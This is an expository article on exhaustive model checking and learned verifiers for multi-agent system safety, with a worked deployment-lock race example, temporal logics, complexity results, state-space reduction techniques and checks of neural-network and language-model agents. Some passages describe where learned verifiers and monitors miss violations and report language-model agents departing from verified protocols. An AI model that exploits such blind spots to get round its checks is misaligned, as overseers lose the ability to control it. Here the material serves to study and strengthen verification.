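# Exhaustive model checking and learned verifiers for the safety of multi-agent systems

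## Model checkers, learned verifiers and the errors each can make

Model checking is an algorithmic method for deciding whether every run of a formal model satisfies a stated property. If a run violates the property, the model checker returns such a run as a counterexample. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, proposed the method independently in the early 1980s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis report in *Model Checking* (2009) that hardware vendors and government agencies routinely depended on it by the time of their Turing Award lecture. Researchers now apply it to groups of AI agents that work at the same time on shared resources.

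A learned verifier is a trained model, often a neural network, whose output people use to judge whether a system, state, plan or recorded run is safe. It answers quickly, even for systems far too large to search exhaustively, but it is sometimes wrong. Exact checkers can also fail, because the search may never finish or may prove a property that holds in the model of the system but not in the system itself.

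### Two agents and one lock

Suppose n software agents maintain the same web service, and only one may deploy a new version at a time. This requirement is called mutual exclusion. The agents share a lock, which is busy whenever at least one agent is deploying. At any moment each agent is *idle*, has *seen* the lock free, or is *deploying*. An idle agent that reads the lock and finds it free moves to *seen*. From there it takes the lock and deploys, then releases the lock and becomes idle again.

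The design has a hole, because reading the lock and taking it are separate steps. With two agents, A and B, four steps are enough to fall through it:

1. A reads the lock and finds it free.
2. B reads the lock and finds it free.
3. A takes the lock and deploys.
4. B, relying on what it read earlier, takes the lock and deploys too.

Agents built on language models have the same fault. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a "structural race condition" as a history in which two agents read the same version of shared data and both commit changes to that version, with no fresh read after the first commit. One agent then silently overwrites the other's changes. *CoAgent* (2026) traces a case on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed by the same software) in which two agents interleave their reads and writes. They leave the cluster in a state it could not have reached if they had worked one after the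 other, in either order.

A model checker can examine such a design only if it is expressed as a transition system. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), the field's standard textbook, defines a transition system as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that gives the possible steps from state to state, one or more initial states, and a labelling that lists which basic facts hold in each state. Each state of the lock system pairs A's condition with B's. Each agent has three possible conditions, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, and each further agent triples the count. The table shows the whole system, which starts with both agents idle. Steps that break the requirement are in bold.

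| State (A, B) | If A moves next | If B moves next |
|---|---|---|
| idle, idle | seen, idle | idle, seen |
| seen, idle | deploying, idle | seen, seen |
| idle, seen | seen, seen | idle, deploying |
| seen, seen | deploying, seen | seen, deploying |
| deploying, idle | idle, idle | no move, lock busy |
| idle, deploying | no move, lock busy | idle, idle |
| deploying, seen | idle, seen | **deploying, deploying** |
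| seen, deploying | **deploying, deploying** | seen, idle |
| deploying, deploying | idle, deploying | deploying, idle |

A run is any path through this table from the initial state. Where both agents can move, the choice is nondeterministic. The model assigns no probability to either move, so a schedule that would occur once in a million deployments counts as much as the usual one. Nondeterminism can also represent a language model's behavior. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a system that treats the language model as a nondeterministic component inside a finite-state machine. The program that coordinates the agents determines the machine's states.

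The fix is to let an agent take the lock only if it is still free, checking and taking it in one indivisible step. Both bold entries then become "no move", and no run reaches the state in which both agents deploy. The other eight states remain reachable. *Principles of Model Checking* analyses a nearly identical lock. It treats the lock as a separate variable, which gives 18 combinations. Eight of these are reachable, none with both processes in the protected section.

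### Stating the property and searching for a violation

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) speaks of single runs, with operators such as G ("always") and F ("at some point"). Computation tree logic (CTL) speaks of branching futures and puts a quantifier in front: A for "on every path from here", E for "on at least one". Write dA for "agent A is deploying" and dB for "agent B is deploying". Mutual exclusion is then

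- in LTL: `G ¬(dA ∧ dB)`
- in CTL: `AG ¬(dA ∧ dB)`

where the first A in the CTL formula is the quantifier and has nothing to do with agent A. For n agents the formula repeats the condition for every pair. Here the two logics agree, since a system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do. They come apart on a property such as `AG EF (both idle)`, which requires that the system can always find its way back to rest. Clarke and colleagues give a formula of this shape as one that LTL cannot express. A further logic, PCTL, adds probabilities, so that one can demand that a violation occur with probability below some bound. For systems of agents, Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, adds logics that describe what agents know and what they can bring about.

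All this applies to language-model agents with little change. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the verification of such agents, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property of the plan as a formula in LTL, CTL or PCTL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks seven CTL properties on plans that a language model writes for a security analyst's work. One property is that the agent may not disconnect a computer from the network before a human has approved.

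A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to violate it. The four steps above are such a run, and nothing the agents do afterwards can undo the violation. A finite run can also reach deadlock, where every agent waits for another and none can move. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for instance that an agent which has seen the lock free gets to deploy. The repaired lock does not guarantee this. A sees the lock free, B then reads it, takes it, deploys and releases it, and B can repeat this forever while A waits. Only the infinite run violates the property, because after any finite part of it A might still get its turn. Baier and Katoen also point out that a system can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing.

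For a property such as mutual exclusion, an exhaustive checker can use an ordinary graph search. It keeps a set of visited states and a list of states still to explore, starting with the initial state. It takes a state from the list, tests whether both agents are deploying in it, and if they are not, adds every successor it has not already seen. If it reaches a bad state, the path that led there is the counterexample. If the list runs empty, the checker has tested every reachable state and the property holds. A search of the flawed lock in order of distance from the start finds one state at distance zero, two at one step, three at two steps, two at three steps, and the collision at four steps, so no shorter counterexample exists. Baier and Katoen show that the search takes time of the order of N(1 + |Φ|) + M, where N is the number of reachable states, M the number of transitions between them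 and |Φ| the length of the condition to test. If N is too large, the checker runs out of memory and returns no verdict.

Exhaustive model checking covers rare schedules that testing can miss. It found five previously unknown errors in one module of the controller of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Testing missed a bug identical to one that a model checker had found, and the bug caused a deadlock during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth.

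### What a verdict of "safe" covers

An exact checker is sound, meaning that its verdict of "safe" is always correct for the model it examined, barring bugs in the checker itself. Whether the real system is also safe depends on how accurate the model is. *Principles of Model Checking* gives an example in which three processes share a number x. One adds 1 if x is below 200, one subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and one resets x to 0 when it equals 200. If each test and the change that follows it form a single step, x stays between 0 and 200. In most real implementations they are two steps, and x can leave that range. With x at 200, the subtracting process passes its test, the resetting process sets x to 0, and the subtraction then makes it −1. Similarly, a model of the deployment lock that merges reading and taking the lock into one step will produce a proof of mutual exclusion even though the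 real agents can still collide.

Agents can also depart from a protocol after it has been verified. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote coordination protocols for groups of three to seven agents that share locks and exchange messages. A model checker searched every interleaving, within limits on the length of the message queues, and a repair agent used the counterexamples to revise each protocol. All 48 protocols eventually passed, 62.5% of them at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. When language-model agents carried out the protocols, 8.8% of the runs under the best-performing monitor still ended in deadlock, because the agents departed from the verified order of steps, which the monitor did not enforce. The proofs were correct, but they covered only agents that follow the protocol.

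The property being checked can also be wrong. One team formalised the requirements for part of a telephone protocol and found that 55% of the informal originals were inconsistent. No search will test a requirement that nobody has written down.

### What a trained classifier does instead

A classifier gives its verdict without searching. Its makers first collect examples with known answers. For the lock, these might be thousands of small locking programs, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" by a model checker. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with most of the labels. Given a new program, the classifier computes a score, say between 0 and 1, with high scores meaning danger. It labels the program unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold that people have chosen. Classifiers are attractive because their running time depends on the length of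 the input and hardly at all on the number of reachable states.

The drawback is that the classifier bases its verdict on resemblance to past examples. It provides no set of visited states to inspect when it labels a program "safe" and no run to replay when it labels one "unsafe". The flawed lock and the repaired one need opposite verdicts but differ in only one condition on one step, so a classifier that has learned the general look of safe locking code will probably treat them alike. How often it gets such pairs right has to be measured, and a good result on one collection of programs is weak evidence about programs of another kind. The classifier also needs a threshold, which an exact checker does not. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more safe programs.

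### Counting the errors

Imagine 10,000 cases, of which 100 are truly unsafe, and a learned verifier with the following record (the figures are invented for illustration).

| | Verdict "safe" | Verdict "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe (100) | missed violation: 10 | caught violation: 90 |
| Truly safe (9,900) | correct clearance: 9,405 | false alarm: 495 |

A *missed violation* is an unsafe case that gets the verdict "safe", and a *false alarm* is a safe case that gets the verdict "unsafe". The *miss rate* is the share of truly unsafe cases that the verifier labels "safe", and the *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly unsafe. If 100 of 10,000 cases are unsafe and the verifier labels 10 of those 100 "safe", the miss rate is 10% and the base rate is 1%.

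Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is just under 95% in this example. A program that answered "safe" every time would reach 99% and miss every violation, so accuracy is close to useless where violations are rare. The base rate also affects how many violations get through. If 20% of the cases were unsafe instead of 1%, a verifier with the same two error rates would let through 200 violations instead of 10, and the unsafe share of the cases it cleared would rise from about 0.1% to about 2.6%. How many misses are tolerable depends on that share and on the harm each miss can do.

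Papers differ on which class they call "positive", so their figures need converting before they can be compared. *Principles of Model Checking* calls a result "negative" when a property fails, so "safe" is the positive class and a missed violation is a false positive. In work on detecting attacks or faults, the violation is usually the positive class, and the same error is a false negative. Papers also use different denominators. The ten misses in the table are 10% of the unsafe cases, 0.1% of all cases and 0.11% of the cases the verifier judged safe, so a verifier with a reported error of 0.1% may miss one violation in ten.

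### Four places for learning

The effect of a learning error depends on where the learned component is used. In the most ambitious use, a classifier takes the whole model and the formula and predicts the model checker's verdict without running the search, so one wrong prediction can pass an entire faulty design as safe.

A learned verifier can instead judge one state, plan or trace, often while the agents are running. This narrower question is not always easier. The state (deploying, seen) is one step from a collision in the flawed lock but harmless in the repaired one. A classifier that receives only the state must classify it the same way in both locks, so it will either miss the danger in the flawed lock or raise a false alarm in the repaired one.

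One can also learn a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for the system, from recorded behaviour and give it to an exact checker. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues discuss, learns a Markov chain (a transition system with a probability on each step) from agents' traces. The checker's result is exact for the surrogate, but applies to the agents only as far as the surrogate represents them accurately. If A and B never read the lock at nearly the same time in the recorded runs, the learned model might not contain the state (seen, seen), and the checker would then prove mutual exclusion for that model.

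The remaining use is to have the learned part propose a proof and an exact procedure check it. One such proof is an invariant, a set of states that includes every initial state and no unsafe state, and that no step can leave. For the lock, a language model might propose "at most one agent is deploying". No agent is deploying at the start, reading and releasing never raise the number of deploying agents, and in the repaired lock an agent can take the lock only when that number is zero. The proposal therefore passes for any number of agents, without the check having to list the states. It fails for the flawed lock, where an agent can begin deploying while another is still deploying. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review, describes a system of this kind called LaM4Inv, which combines a language model with bounded model checking to find invariants for program loops.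 If the check is sound, a bad guess wastes time but cannot cause a violation in the model to be missed.

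## How agents multiply states, and how exact checkers cope

An exact checker returns no verdict if its search runs out of memory or time, and adding agents is the quickest way to cause this. Each added agent triples the number of states in the deployment lock, from 9 with two agents to 27 with three. With n agents there are up to 3^n global states, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 agents and 1.2 × 10^19 for 40. This exponential growth is called the state-space explosion.

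In the flawed lock, the agents can reach every one of these combinations, because any number of them can read the lock while it is free and then deploy one after another. The repair removes every state in which two or more agents deploy, leaving 2^n states in which nobody deploys and n × 2^(n−1) in which exactly one agent does. That makes 8 states for two agents, 11.5 million for 20 and 23 trillion for 40. With 40 agents, the correct design has far fewer states than the faulty one, but still far too many to list.

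Two bits can record one agent's condition, so a 20-agent state fits in 5 bytes. The full list of 3.5 billion states takes about 17 gigabytes, which a good workstation can hold. For 40 agents, the list would take about 120 million terabytes, and a checker that visited a million states a second would need about 385,000 years to cover them all.

Realistic agents have more than three conditions each, so the growth is steeper. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) models an Estonian election with an election authority and a coercer who punishes voters. With a single candidate on the ballot, each added voter multiplies the number of states by roughly 50, from about 110 with one voter to 5,500 with two, 270,000 with three and 13 million with four.

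The state explosion is a much bigger obstacle to proofs than to finding shallow mistakes. In the flawed lock, the collision is four steps from the start regardless of the number of agents. With 40 agents, only about 134,000 states are within four steps, so a breadth-first search finds the collision after checking at most that many. The checker has to search further only if there is no violation or the nearest one is deeper.

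### The formula multiplies too

To check an LTL formula, a checker first translates the formula's negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts an infinite run exactly when the run violates the formula. It then moves the system and the automaton forward together, so each state of the combined product pairs a system state with an automaton state. The system violates the formula if some run of the product passes through accepting states infinitely often. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, give the size of the automaton as 2^O(m) for a formula of length m. For a system with N states, the search may therefore have to cover N × 2^O(m) pairs.

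For mutual exclusion, the automaton has only two states, one for "no collision yet" and one for "collision". Other rules need larger automata. For example, a rule might require at least one of the n agents to stay out of every release so that it can review the release independently. A run violates this rule if every agent deploys at some point. To recognise such a run, the automaton needs a separate state for each possible set of agents that have deployed so far, which makes 2^n states. In the product, each agent has five possible conditions instead of three, because an agent that is idle or has seen the lock free may or may not have deployed before. For 20 agents, the product has about 95 trillion states, compared with 3.5 billion for the system alone.

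This growth can stop a checker even when the system is small. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) kept a system of agents and counters at about 1,000 states and lengthened the formula by requiring two agents to bring the count to more and more values. The running time rose linearly up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. From 19 values on, all three programs they used to build the automaton ran out of resources, so the check never began.

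### What complexity theory establishes

Complexity theorists measure the time and memory an algorithm needs against the length of its input, so their results depend on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole graph of global states, these requirements look modest. Early CTL algorithms took time linear in the sizes of the graph and the formula, while early LTL algorithms took time linear in the size of the graph but exponential in the size of the formula, as *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) recounts. *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (2011) classifies CTL model checking as P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. *Model checking: the interval way* (2019) lists LTL model checking as PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

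Engineers describe each agent separately instead of writing out the graph, so a description of 40 agents is only about twice as long as one of 20. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) reports that model checking ranges from PSPACE-complete to undecidable when its complexity is measured against the size of such a modular description. For both CTL and LTL, it is PSPACE-complete. CTL loses its advantage over LTL because CTL checking is efficient relative to the size of the graph, which is exponentially larger than the description.

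Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic of strategy, replaces the quantifiers of CTL with statements about what a group of agents can enforce. The formula `⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F dA` means that agent A has a strategy that guarantees it will eventually deploy, whatever the other agents do. An engineer could use ATL to check whether two defenders can keep an attacker out, or whether two colluding agents can force a bad outcome. The answer depends on what the agents can observe and remember.

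| Logic | Input: the whole graph | Input: a compact description |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL, agents see the full state | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, agents see part of the state and have no memory | polynomial time with an NP oracle | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL, agents see part of the state and remember everything | undecidable | undecidable |

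EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. P^NEXP is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given instant answers to questions in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. He and colleagues established the P^NEXP entry in October 2026, correcting an earlier paper that had put the problem in NEXP. Checking ATL\*, which allows full LTL formulas inside the strategy operator, takes doubly exponential time even on an explicit graph if the agents remember everything.

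No algorithm can solve every instance of the problem in the last row. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by building, for any Turing machine, a game in which the formula holds exactly when the machine never halts, so a checker that always answered correctly would solve the halting problem. This row is the most realistic one for strategic questions, because an agent usually sees only its own part of the system and keeps a record of what it has seen. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable in some restricted cases, such as hierarchical observation, in which one can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as the next.

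MCMAS, the best-known model checker for multi-agent systems, avoids the problem by considering only memoryless strategies, which choose actions from the current observation alone. If it finds no strategy that lets a group of attackers cause a breach, attackers who remember earlier observations may still have one, so the check can miss a real violation. Ordinary safety properties such as mutual exclusion do not have this weakness, because they cover all runs, whatever strategy produced them.

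A worst-case result describes a whole family of inputs. Few theorists believe that any algorithm can solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time, because it would make a long list of other problems easy too. For EXPTIME-complete problems, a proof rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. So every remedy for the state explosion must fail on some systems, but it may still work on a particular one. For example, the repaired lock with 40 agents is an instance of a PSPACE-complete problem, yet a one-line invariant is enough to verify it.

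Two programs can also differ greatly in speed when the problems they solve have the same complexity. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared their tool, ATL\*AS, with MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of MCMAS. Both have doubly exponential worst cases. The tools checked whether each of several processes competing for a resource can make sure it never waits forever. With six processes, the system had only 257 states, but ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours. MCMAS-SL[1G] was slower because it built larger automata and used a slower method to solve the resulting games.

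### Handling sets of states at once

Some exact checkers cover every state without listing them one by one. A symbolic checker represents a set of states as a Boolean function of the bits that encode a state. It stores the function as an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph that tests the bits in a fixed order and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The checker merges identical parts of the graph and omits tests that don't affect the result.

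The set "at most one agent is deploying" shows why this helps. The diagram goes through the agents in order and only has to record whether one has been deploying so far. This needs about three nodes per agent, so about 120 nodes describe the 23 trillion reachable states of the repaired lock with 40 agents. To search, the checker combines the diagram of the current set with a diagram of the transition relation to get all successors of the set in one operation. It adds these successors to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond* is one of the best-known early papers on the method.

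MCMAS and MCK, another checker for agents, both use decision diagrams. *Logic Column 19* (2007) describes how they extend the technique to formulas about knowledge. The checker computes the set of all states that satisfy the formula and tests whether a given state belongs to it. The method is exact because the diagram represents the same set as a list of the states would, but the diagram's size can depend heavily on the order in which it tests variables. For example, a diagram expressing that each of n agents holds the same file version as its partner stays small if it tests partners next to each other. It grows exponentially if it tests all the agents before their partners, because it must keep track of every agent's version. For some functions, such as multiplication, the diagram is exponentially large in any order.

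Bounded model checking gives up completeness to avoid such diagrams. It fixes a number of steps k and builds one large Boolean formula that is true exactly when some sequence of k steps starts in an initial state, follows the transition relation and reaches a bad state. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. For the flawed lock, no such values exist at k = 3, but at k = 4 the solver finds values that describe the steps to the collision, whether there are 2 agents or 40.

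Every violation that this method finds is a real run of the model. If it finds none, the model is safe for k steps but may still fail later, so the check is not a full proof. k-induction can complete the proof by also showing that k safe steps in a row can never lead to an unsafe one. This works immediately for the repaired lock because no step leads from one deploying agent to two. It often fails elsewhere because the solver may start from a sequence of safe states that no real run visits.

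IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, removes such unreachable states one family at a time. It never writes out a long sequence and instead puts many small questions to a SAT solver, each about a single step:

1. The checker keeps a series of sets F0, F1, …, Fk. F0 holds the initial states. Each later Fi contains every state reachable within i steps, and usually many unreachable ones.
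2. It looks for a state in Fk that is unsafe.
3. If it finds one, it looks for a predecessor in the set before, then for a predecessor of that state, and so on. A chain that arrives at an initial state is a counterexample.
4. If a state in the chain has no predecessor in the set before, the checker removes it. It then drops details of that state that played no part in the argument, and so removes a whole group of similar states with it.
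5. When Fk contains no unsafe state, the checker adds a new set and carries over every exclusion that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an invariant, and the property holds.

For the repaired lock, the exclusions have the form "agents i and j are not both deploying". With 40 agents there are 780 exclusions, which form a short proof covering 23 trillion states. The method is sound, and in principle it always terminates on a finite system. It works poorly when no short list of exclusions describes an invariant. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, ran a single-threaded version of their IC3 program on 840 hardware tasks with a limit of one hour each. It solved 606, against 533 for the next-best IC3 program, and ran out of time on 225 and out of memory on 9. Generalisation, the dropping of details in step 4, has a large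 effect on speed, and researchers have added learned guidance to this step.

### Visiting fewer states

Other methods shrink the search by skipping states or runs that cannot change the verdict. Partial-order reduction uses the fact that independent steps lead to the same state in either order. Suppose each of 20 agents runs its own tests before it looks at the lock. Because the agents can finish in any order, the checker may have to visit a state for every possible set of finished agents, which makes 2^20, or about a million, states. If it fixes one order, it visits only 21 states.

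To do this soundly, the checker must ensure that no later action by another agent can interfere with the step it brings forward. Private tests meet this condition, but reading the lock does not, because B could take the lock first and A would no longer find it free. Partial-order reduction therefore helps a lot where agents mostly work alone and little where they constantly use shared data, which is where collisions happen. It preserves formulas that do not count individual steps, so LTL without the "next" operator is safe to check this way.

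Symmetry reduction applies when the agents are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them turns each possible run into another possible run. The checker then needs to record only how many agents are at each step, such as deploying, and not which ones. A state of the lock becomes three numbers that add up to n, which gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 states. For 20 agents, that is 231 states instead of 3.5 billion, and the repaired lock has only 41. The reduction preserves properties that treat all agents alike, which include mutual exclusion but not "A never deploys before B".

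Most of this saving disappears when agents have memory. If each agent also remembers which of ten versions it is about to deploy, it has 30 possible conditions, and there are about 28 trillion ways to spread 20 agents over them. That is far fewer than 30^20, but still too many for any checker to list. The problem is worse for agents that run on a language model, because two copies of the same agent are in different conditions as soon as their conversations differ. If the agents also have different permissions or instructions, swapping them changes the system, so there is no longer any symmetry to use.

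Lossless reductions such as these often leave the model too large. Kim and colleagues write that lossless abstractions typically shrink the state space by up to an order of magnitude. In their voting model, each added voter multiplies the number of states by about 50, so a tenfold reduction does not offset the addition of one voter.

### Forgetting details, and splitting the proof

Abstraction discards information by grouping the system's states into abstract states. The checker allows a step from one abstract state to another if any state in the first can step to any state in the second. The abstract system can then do everything the real one can, and usually more, so if the abstract system never reaches a collision, the real one doesn't either.

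An abstraction of the repaired lock can ignore whether an agent that is not deploying has read the lock. Each agent is then either deploying or not, and at most one deploys at a time, so n + 1 states remain (21 for 20 agents). The checker can still prove that no collision occurs. But if the model stores the lock as a separate variable and the abstraction drops that variable, any agent in the abstract model can start deploying at any time, so the checker reports a collision that the real agents cannot produce.

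Counterexample-guided refinement deals with such false alarms by replaying the abstract counterexample on the full model. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real. Otherwise, the checker identifies the missing detail that blocks the run, restores it and checks again. In the lock example, the second agent's step fails because the lock is busy, so the checker restores the lock variable. This loop never reports a real violation as safe, but it can restore so much detail that the number of states explodes again.

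Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, let a user who knows the application choose which variables to remove. Their tool then rewrites the agents' descriptions without building the global graph. It can produce a may-abstraction, which keeps every step of the original model and may add others, so any property of all runs that holds in it also holds in the original. It can also produce a must-abstraction, which contains only steps from the original, so if such a property fails in it, the property also fails in the original. The result is inconclusive if the property fails in the may-abstraction but holds in the must-abstraction.

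Abstraction can remove most of a model's states and still make room for only a few more agents. In *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim checked a ring of learning agents that share what they have learned while an attacker impersonates one of them. With five agents, the abstraction removed 99.3% of the states. But each further agent multiplied the size of the full model by roughly 50, and the largest ring they could check grew only from five agents to seven.

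Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the global system. It proves a property of A and B together by showing that A behaves correctly under some assumption about B, then checking separately that B meets that assumption. For the repaired lock, a suitable assumption is that every other agent starts deploying only when the lock is free and keeps the lock busy until it has finished. Checking one agent against this assumption involves a handful of states. Forty such checks replace one check of 23 trillion states, and if the agents are identical, a single check is enough.

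The argument is sound for safety properties, even though it looks circular because each agent's good behaviour depends on everyone else's. Some agent would have to break the rule first, and until then all the others would have kept it. Finding the right assumption is hard. If it is too weak, A fails its check even when the whole system is safe, and if it is too strong, B does. For tightly coupled agents, the smallest workable assumption may be almost as complicated as the agents themselves.

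### Any number of agents

A proof for 20 agents does not cover 21, and many systems let agents join and leave while they run. Parameterised verification is the problem of determining whether a property holds for every number of agents. The problem is undecidable in general, as Kouvaros notes, but many systems have a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more produces no new behaviour. For those systems, checking every size up to the cutoff is enough.

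Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio found procedures that compute cutoffs for several types of communication. A cutoff always exists when all agents move in step. In other settings it may not, although the known exceptions mostly involve unusual cyclic behaviour in which the number of possible repetitions depends on the exact number of agents. Their tool MCMAS-P, an extension of MCMAS, verified gathering and foraging algorithms for robot swarms of any size. For agents that take turns, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a simple procedure. MCMAS-P counts how many different agents the formula refers to, uses that count to set the size of the system it builds, and checks that system with decision diagrams.

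Another approach, described by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, keeps as many ordinary agents as the formula mentions and combines the rest into one abstract "zero-one agent". This agent records whether each possible condition is occupied by at least one of the agents it represents, but not by how many. For the lock, the two ordinary agents have 9 combinations of conditions, and the zero-one agent has 7 states because at least one of the three conditions must be occupied. At most 63 states therefore cover every system of three or more agents. In the repaired lock, neither ordinary agent can start deploying while any other agent is deploying, so no two agents ever collide. The two-agent system needs a separate check, which has 8 states.

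This works because an agent at the lock reacts only to whether somebody is deploying. If agents acted on the number of votes, treating them as a crowd would lose that number. Kouvaros and colleagues likewise assume that agents can tell which actions occurred but not how many agents performed them, and they cover only properties over a fixed number of steps.

### Measured limits

In published experiments on multi-agent systems, the practical limit is often between four and seven agents. The table compares a direct check with the best result after a reduction. UPPAAL, which appears in two rows, is a model checker that many researchers use for communicating and timed processes.

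| Source | System | Direct check | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamroga and Kim | learning agents and an attacker, in UPPAAL | 5 agents: 21 million states, 123 s; out of memory at 6 | variables removed, 7 agents: 41 million states, 682 s; out of memory at 8 |
| Kim and colleagues | election with one candidate, in UPPAAL | 4 voters: 13 million states, 59 s; out of memory at 5 | variables removed, 7 voters: 64 million states, 821 s |
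| Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli | agents with counters | nearly 500,000 states, over 27 hours | decision diagrams: over 3 million states, under 1.5 hours |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | colony that needs guards, over 4 time steps | 6 agents: no result after 1 hour | checks of 2 and 3 agents, about 6 s in total, settle all sizes |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the logics, machines and models differ. UPPAAL handled a million states in a few seconds, while the explicit version of ATL\*AS needed more than a day for half as many. This is because ATL\*AS solves a game between the agents and their opponents, while UPPAAL here only searches for bad states. Within each row, handling states faster allows a few more agents, but only the parameterised check does not depend on their number.

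Exact checking can still be useful for small systems. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli modelled five servers, one attacker and two defenders with a shared budget, and checked versions with over a million states in under an hour. They repeated the check with different budgets to find the smallest one that guaranteed the defenders could keep a server from staying compromised. It was 10 units under one rule for reacting to suspicious events and 14 under two others. To keep the problem decidable, they gave the defenders full information and, as a substitute for partial observation, restricted their actions according to how suspicious each server looked. The guarantee depends on that substitute.

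Exact checkers for digital circuits can solve most of the pure safety questions set in competition. The Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC) gives each program one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per task. rIC3, which runs IC3, bounded checking and k-induction side by side, solved 248 of 319 tasks in the main bit-level track of HWMCC (2024). A year later it solved 274 of 330, proving 175 designs safe and finding a violation in the other 99, as Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*. The organisers had removed every task that all entrants could solve within ten seconds, so the success rate on everyday problems is probably higher. All the programs together left 86 of 594 bit-level tasks unsolved, and 171 of 640 in the tracks that describe circuits with whole numbers and arrays.

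IC3 needs only states made of bits, a transition relation and a set of bad states, so it can check finite models of agents as well as circuits. A team that only wants to know whether its agents can reach a bad state may therefore have more success with a hardware checker than with a tool built for strategic logics, although the competition's tasks don't directly measure the difference.

The competition also tests whether the checkers themselves have bugs. In the bit-level safety track, a verdict of "safe" counts only if it comes with a certificate that a separate program accepts, and a verdict of "unsafe" needs a run that a simulator can replay. In 2025 the bit-level tracks produced 992 certificates of safety, of which 9 were wrong, and 833 violating runs, of which 23 were wrong. A verdict with a faulty certificate may still be true, but it is unsupported. Validating the answers took 33 hours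 of computing, compared with 900 hours for finding them. According to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025), rIC3 outperformed ABC, the strongest earlier checker, even while producing certificates, which ABC did not.

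## What is checked when the agents are neural networks or language models

The deployment lock came with a table of every possible step. Neural networks and language models have no such table, so engineers must construct the states and steps before a checker can search them. Even if the search is exhaustive, its result applies only to what they constructed. They can construct the states and steps by querying the agents at every state the system reaches, or by encoding the agents' arithmetic as constraints. For language models, they can instead check just the program around the model, or have a language model translate a plan into formal terms.

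### Querying the agents at every state

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring high rewards. It produces a policy, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. Researchers often describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a transition system in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. Once every agent has a fixed policy, no free choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. A probabilistic checker can then compute the exact chance that the agents ever collide.

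Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, build this chain without first writing out the whole MDP:

1. At the initial state, their tool gives each agent's network the part of the state that this agent observes.
2. It combines the agents' answers into one joint action.
3. It adds only the states to which this joint action can lead, with their probabilities.
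4. It repeats these steps for every new state. When no new states appear, it passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

Model checking takes less work here because it can skip the actions that the policies don't choose. In one factory task, four agents each control a machine and have three actions, which makes up to 81 joint actions per state. The full MDP has 10.3 million states and about 2 billion transitions, but the trained policies reach only about 11,600 of those states. Storm calculated a 0.58 probability that the policies finish all jobs and a 0.22 probability of a collision, in which two machines work on the same job at once. The policies perform poorly, but these probabilities are exact for the model.

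*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that take turns, where the tool queries only one network per state. The table compares checking the whole MDP with checking only the states the trained policies can reach.

| Source | Task | Whole MDP | Trained policies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | factory, 4 agents | out of memory after 22 minutes | 11,629 states, 8,440 s |
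| Gross and colleagues | dining philosophers | out of memory at 11 agents | up to 18 agents |
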